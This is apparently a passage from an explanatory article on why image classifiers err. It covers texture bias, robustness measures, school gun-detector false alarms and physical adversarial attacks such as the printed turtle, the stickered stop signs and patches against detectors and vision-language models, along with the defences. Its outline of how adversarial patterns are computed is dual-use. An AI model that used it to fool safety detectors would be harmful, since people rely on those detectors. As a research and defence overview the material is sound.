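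Peychev and colleagues built a program that sorts each error into a category, starting with the least serious, and ran it on 962 models. The program first accepts answers that are equivalent to the label or include it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant. Next, it accepts answers that name something else in the picture, such as the barn behind an ox. Missing labels for these other objects explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors.

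Many of the remaining errors were confusions between very similar classes. These made up as many as 88% of the errors for animals and other organisms, compared with at most 50% for man-made objects. The program identifies what a network confused but not which cue misled it, so these figures can't be used to estimate the share of errors caused by texture. They do show that many of the wrong answers are ones a person might also give.

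### Does texture predict failure on other tests?

In the 2023 version of their paper, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also compared the models' error ratios with their results on other test sets. The texture ratio had a correlation of 0.93 with results on ImageNet-R, 0.96 with ImageNet-A and 0.98 with ObjectNet. No other ratio had a higher correlation with any of the three.

These correlations don't show that texture causes most of the failures on these tests. The correlation is highest for ObjectNet, which varies viewpoint and background rather than surface. The ratios for shape and for unusual breeds or types also had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with ObjectNet, so the relationship isn't specific to texture.

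How these ratios are calculated may add to the problem. According to the paper, the results on the other test sets were also error ratios, and dividing two quantities by the same number can make them rise and fall together. Suppose two models both misclassify 40% of photographs with unusual textures and 60% of ObjectNet. If their overall error rates are 20% and 10%, the first model's ratios are 2 and 3, and the second model's are 4 and 6. Both ratios double, although the two models do equally well on both sets of images.

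Training experiments give more direct evidence. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with different amounts of blur, and more blur made the networks less sensitive to unusual textures but more sensitive to unusual poses, which are a more common cause of failure than unusual textures. Stronger colour changes helped with unusual colours and lighting but also made the networks worse at poses.

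### Why better classifiers usually do better on everything

Across 209 models, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that overall accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy on each kind of unusual photograph. This is partly because overall accuracy includes the unusual photographs. Photographs that differ mainly in pose or background make up 60% of the set, so a model can hardly improve overall without improving on them. But the 283 photographs with an unusual texture make up less than 1% of the set, so their inclusion can't explain why models with higher overall accuracy also do better on them.

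A network can be better than another at recognising blurred photographs without being trained on blur, simply because it is better at recognising photographs in general. Suppose that ten ordinary photographs have difficulties from 1 to 10, and that a network recognises every photograph whose difficulty doesn't exceed its skill. Blurring adds 3 to each difficulty. A network with a skill of 7 then recognises seven of the ordinary photographs and four of the blurred ones, while a network with a skill of 9 recognises nine and six.

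A higher score on shifted images may therefore reflect only a better classifier in general. Researchers use effective robustness to measure what is left after allowing for this:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

$A_{\text{shifted}}$ and $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ are the network's accuracies on shifted and ordinary images. The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on shifted images for a given ordinary accuracy, based on a line fitted to other networks. In the example, a network that scores 70% on ordinary photographs should score 40% on blurred ones, and one that scores 90% should score 60%.

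Suppose a third network also has a skill of 7, but blur adds only 1 to each difficulty for it. It scores 70% on ordinary photographs and 60% on blurred ones, so its effective robustness is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The network with a skill of 9 also scores 60% on blurred photographs, but its effective robustness is zero.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) applies the same kind of comparison to networks and people. It plots their accuracy on the usual validation set against their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and fits a line to the results.

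Better ordinary accuracy may also explain some of the gains from the training methods described earlier. Explicit language guidance raised accuracy on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet-R, so some or all of its gain on ImageNet-R may have come from a better classifier overall. This can't explain the gain Geirhos and colleagues got by training a ResNet-50 on stylised and ordinary photographs together, because the model improved on ImageNet-C but got slightly worse on ImageNet.

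### Do CLIP's gains come from its data?

CLIP learned from captions and from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and either could explain why it copes better with unusual images. The two large comparisons of models give more support to the number of pictures. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models trained on larger datasets were more accurate on all kinds of unusual photographs, while methods designed to improve robustness brought no significant gain. Peychev and colleagues found that models trained on more data made fewer severe errors than other models with the same accuracy, which is close to what effective robustness is meant to measure.

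The variety of the training data probably matters as well as its quantity. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which include cartoons, toys and embroidery, so its training data may resemble much of ImageNet-R. ImageNet contains few such images. If so, CLIP's higher score would reflect training on similar pictures rather than an ability to generalise to a new kind.

CLIP's effective robustness is also hard to interpret. The fitted line usually comes from networks trained on ImageNet, whose training images resemble the ImageNet test photographs. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score may understate its accuracy on images like those in its own training data. That would make its effective robustness look larger.

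Youbi Idrissi's and Peychev's groups published their comparisons before 2024. The models of 2025 and 2026 probably make fewer errors on these tests, but we can't tell from the older results whether texture now accounts for a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Gun detectors in schools

Recognition systems in everyday use also make mistakes, but public accounts rarely establish why. One of the best-documented recent cases occurred at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert, a system that scans security video for guns, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of Doritos.

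According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

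Accounts of what triggered the alert differ. Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, and blamed the lighting on the bag, according to The Baltimore Banner. The Banner also reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had looked like a threat. WMAR, a local television station, reported that the Inspector General had pointed to the position of his hand while he was holding something.

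This doesn't show that texture was the cause. The position of a hand around an object is a matter of shape and pose. Light on a shiny bag would be more like the problems with reflective materials, but the company's explanation isn't experimental evidence. To find the cause, someone would have to run the same detector on the same scene with a matt bag, and again with the shiny bag and a different hand position.

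There is also some evidence that the image could mislead a person. In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued the school board, the company and others. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that the system reported 90% confidence, and that Omnilert's own staff reviewed the image and approved the alert before forwarding it. If so, the image resembled a gun to people as well as to the network, although the reviewers may have approved anything doubtful to be safe. No court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert has since apologised, and the school district still uses the system (TMZ, *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

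The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the Inspector General found that 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The Banner makes the narrower claim that fewer than 1% of the alerts needed a police response. Both figures are shares of alerts, so they don't give the detector's error rate on harmless objects. For example, if cameras filmed a million harmless objects and one gun, and the system flagged the gun and 99 of the harmless objects, 99% of its alerts would be false positives, but it would have wrongly flagged less than 0.01% of the harmless objects.

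In Oviedo, Florida, a middle school went into lockdown after a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes has people check each alert, but Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check failed too. In a message to parents, the principal didn't mention the clarinet's surface but warned about students "pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet may have mattered.

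Omnilert's weapons detection system failed for a simpler reason at Antioch High School in Nashville, where it raised no alert when a student shot and killed another student in January 2025. The company confirmed to Undark, for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), that the gun had not been visible to any camera running the detection software.

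## Can a surface be designed to cause errors?

A program with access to a classifier's weights can compute a surface pattern that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label from most viewpoints. Training a network to rely on shape rather than texture offers little protection by itself. Other defences can help more, but they lower accuracy on ordinary images, take more computing time or work only against small patches.

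### Accidental and computed patterns

The leopard-print sofa misleads a classifier by accident. Its maker wanted it to look like a leopard's coat, so a person can see why a program might answer "jaguar". A pattern computed to cause errors needn't resemble the wrong answer. Researchers call an input altered to cause an error an adversarial example. In the usual digital version, the change is so small that people hardly notice it.

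To find such a change, the program works out how each input number affects the score of the wrong class, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that raises that score. Suppose that changing one number by a single brightness level, out of 255, raises the score for "rifle" by 0.0001. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 numbers, so changing all of them raises the score by about 15, which would change almost any answer. In real networks the effects don't simply add together, so the program usually takes many small steps and recalculates after each one.

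### Why a printed pattern is harder to make

A digital pattern fits one exact grid of pixels. When someone prints it on an object, the pixels in a photo of it vary with distance, angle and lighting, and the printer and camera add errors. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that patterns made in the standard way often stop working after small changes like these.

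Their solution was to look for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log p(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original surface, $x'$ is the altered one, and $t$ is a randomly chosen view, including its lighting and camera noise. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong class $y$. The second penalises visible differences $d$ in colour, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

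Suppose pattern A gives "rifle" a probability of 99% from one viewpoint but 5% from two others, while pattern B gives it 70%, 60% and 65%. A is better from the first viewpoint, but its average log probability is −2.0, compared with −0.43 for B, so the program selects B. However, a pattern generally has to differ more from the original surface to work from more kinds of view.

### The turtle and the stop sign

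Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surfaces computed to make an image classifier give a specific wrong answer, chosen at random for each object. The classifier was Inception-v3, a CNN with 78.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They photographed each object 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints.

| Object | Chosen wrong answer | Named as chosen | Another wrong answer | Correct |
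|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier identified copies with ordinary surfaces correctly every time, so the computed surfaces caused the errors. Two objects are a small sample, but a larger simulation gave similar results. It paired each of ten digital objects with 20 wrong answers, and on average the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 83.4% of views. This rate varied a good deal between pairings.

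In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered road signs with posters and stickers. They averaged over real photographs and simulated changes. The table shows the share of views in which the classifier gave the intended wrong answer, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Altered sign | Classifier trained on | Fixed camera | Moving car |
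|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-like stickers | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | US signs | 73.3% | – |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | German signs, with US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves, and the one for US signs had only three convolutional layers and 17 classes. They also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen answer in 70% of cases for the first classifier and 60% for the second, and any wrong answer in 90% and 100%. They compared the stickered signs with clean ones, so the figures don't show how many errors random stickers of the same size would have caused.

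A car also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a response to the road-sign work. Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their method could fool detectors too.

An attack's success against a research model is weak evidence that it will work on a commercial product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against one function of one system, but they didn't carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems have a form of spatial memory, which may let them keep track of a sign after they stop detecting it.

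### Tests on newer models

The turtle and road-sign results are dated because they involved small or old CNNs. More recent tests show that transformers and vision-language models are also vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) used patches designed to look realistic. They reduced one ViT's accuracy from 99.4% to 33.4%, while a version trained on the larger ImageNet-21k fell from the same starting accuracy to 59.6%. The high starting accuracy suggests the task was much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the drops may not apply to ordinary ImageNet classification.

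In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared six detectors with five small vision-language models. Each model had to draw a box around the one person in a photograph. They computed a separate patch for each model and pasted it onto the person's body. Because a patch also hides part of the body, they counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. A model's failure rate was the percentage of those photographs on which the computed patch made it fail.

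The table shows the failure rates for seven of the eleven models, divided by what the model did instead.

| Model | Type | Failed | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO-World | Detector | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
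| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

The two types overlap so much that replacing a detector with a vision-language model wouldn't necessarily make a system safer. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because the rest of the system can't distinguish it from a correct box. The kind of failure can also change with the setting. On street scenes filmed from a car, InternVL3-2B failed less often (35.4%), but most of its failures were now misplaced boxes. It found few of the pedestrians even without a patch, so the 35.4% rate is based on only 305 of the 999 images.

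The same study offers some evidence that computed patterns go out of date. One of its image sets shows people wearing shirts with patterns computed to fool older detectors. All eleven models found the person in at least 95% of these photographs when no new patch was added.

In these tests, the models had to find people, and an attacker with full access to the model added the patches digitally. The vision-language models have about 3 billion parameters or fewer, so we can't infer from the results how a large chatbot would do. *Tex3D* (2026) returned to whole objects, using computed surfaces meant to make four robot-control models fail at their tasks. Its tests included 3D-printed objects and a real robot arm, but those models output movements instead of labels for what is in an image.

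### Is texture bias the reason?

Texture bias seems an obvious explanation for these errors, since only the surfaces of the turtle and the stop sign were changed. If it were the main explanation, networks that classify mainly by shape should be much harder to fool.

Some results suggest that classifiers that rely more on shape than texture are harder to attack. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet classified attacked images more accurately than one trained on ImageNet alone. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models to find scores that predict resistance to small pixel changes. A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 6% of the variation. Shape bias on cue-conflict images was among the better predictors, especially for the strongest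 of the three attacks.

But that correlation doesn't show that shape bias protects a network. Some of the 144 models had undergone adversarial training, which tends to raise both shape bias and resistance to attack. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's networks without such training, shape bias wasn't correlated with resistance.

Co and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*. They attacked the ResNet-50s that Geirhos and colleagues had trained, computing a separate universal pattern for each network. A universal pattern is a single faint overlay that causes errors on most images, whatever they show.

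| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 7.7% | 13% |
| Both | 74.6% | 8.3% | 11% |

The network trained only on stylised images classifies mainly by shape, but the pattern computed for it was almost as damaging as the one computed for the ordinary network. It was better at resisting patterns computed for other networks. Co and colleagues conclude that stylised training changes which features an attacker can exploit but doesn't remove the weakness. That makes sense, because a network also has to compute contours from pixels, and a pattern can disrupt that calculation as well as the recognition of textures such as fur.

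Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that shape bias and resistance to adversarial attacks can even be associated with opposite properties. They added noise of varying coarseness to photographs and measured which kinds disrupted recognition in 14 people and 76 networks. People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, such as detail that repeats between 20 and 40 times across the image. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, and a four-octave band could run from 10 to 160 repeats.

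Networks with narrower bands, closer in width to the human band, tended to have a higher shape bias, and people have the highest. Among ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, however, those with wider bands resisted attacks better. So making a network more resistant also made its band less like the human one.

The patterns also vary with the model. In Liang and colleagues' study, patches computed for detectors were full of fine detail, while those for vision-language models contained marks that resembled writing. Texture bias can't easily account for the writing-like marks. It may make some attacks easier, but the evidence doesn't support it as the general cause of the vulnerability. None of these comparisons between shape-biased and texture-biased networks used printed objects. A direct test would be to compute a surface for each network, print both on the same object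 and photograph them from the same viewpoints.

### What do the defences cost?

Adversarial training takes much more computing time than ordinary training, roughly eleven times as much if the program alters each image in ten steps. It also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and Subramanian and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training lowered it further and made networks sensitive to more kinds of noise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues, from tests on highly ranked adversarially trained classifiers, that the training does not give a network human judgement in general. The usual form of adversarial training allows only a tiny change to each pixel, so it may not prepare a network for a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

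A simpler defence is to combine networks. When Co and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the three networks in the table above, ordinary accuracy stayed at 76.0%, but accuracy under the worst attack rose to only 20.4%. Averaging also takes about three times as much computing time as using one network. The attacks were computed for single networks, so a pattern designed against all three might lower accuracy further.

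Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a stated size. One approach covers different parts of the image in turn, with masks placed so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same answer under every mask, the patch can't have changed that answer, because one of the masked images didn't show it. With 36 masks, the classifier must process 36 images instead of one, and an object may become unrecognisable if a mask hides an important part.

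*CertMask* (2025) measures certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which it can prove that no permitted patch would change the classifier's answer. Its ImageNet tests allow patches covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, 3% is a square about 39 pixels wide, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a turtle or sofa with a computed pattern over its whole surface. *MRCert* (2026) has a setting that trades computing time against robustness. Some variants of this kind of defence can't handle two patches at once.

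One of those variants uses a BagNet, which evaluates small squares of an image separately. A small patch can affect only the few squares it touches, so its influence is easier to contain. Forcing a network to rely on local cues can therefore help protect it, which is another reason not to equate texture bias with vulnerability to attack.

Any defence can also look stronger than it is if the attack used to test it fails for technical reasons. Hoak, Li and McDaniel excluded seven networks modelled on the brain's first visual area because the attack software couldn't calculate usable gradients for them. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of such networks.

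A system can also compare a camera's data with data from another sensor, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A printed pattern that causes errors in classifying the camera image shouldn't have the same effect on a measurement of the object's shape. But Liang and colleagues note that researchers have extended patch attacks to other sensors and to combinations of sensors, so adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee protection. It also makes the hardware more expensive, and the system needs a rule for handling conflicting readings. A program that sorts existing photographs can't use this defence because it has no data from a second sensor.
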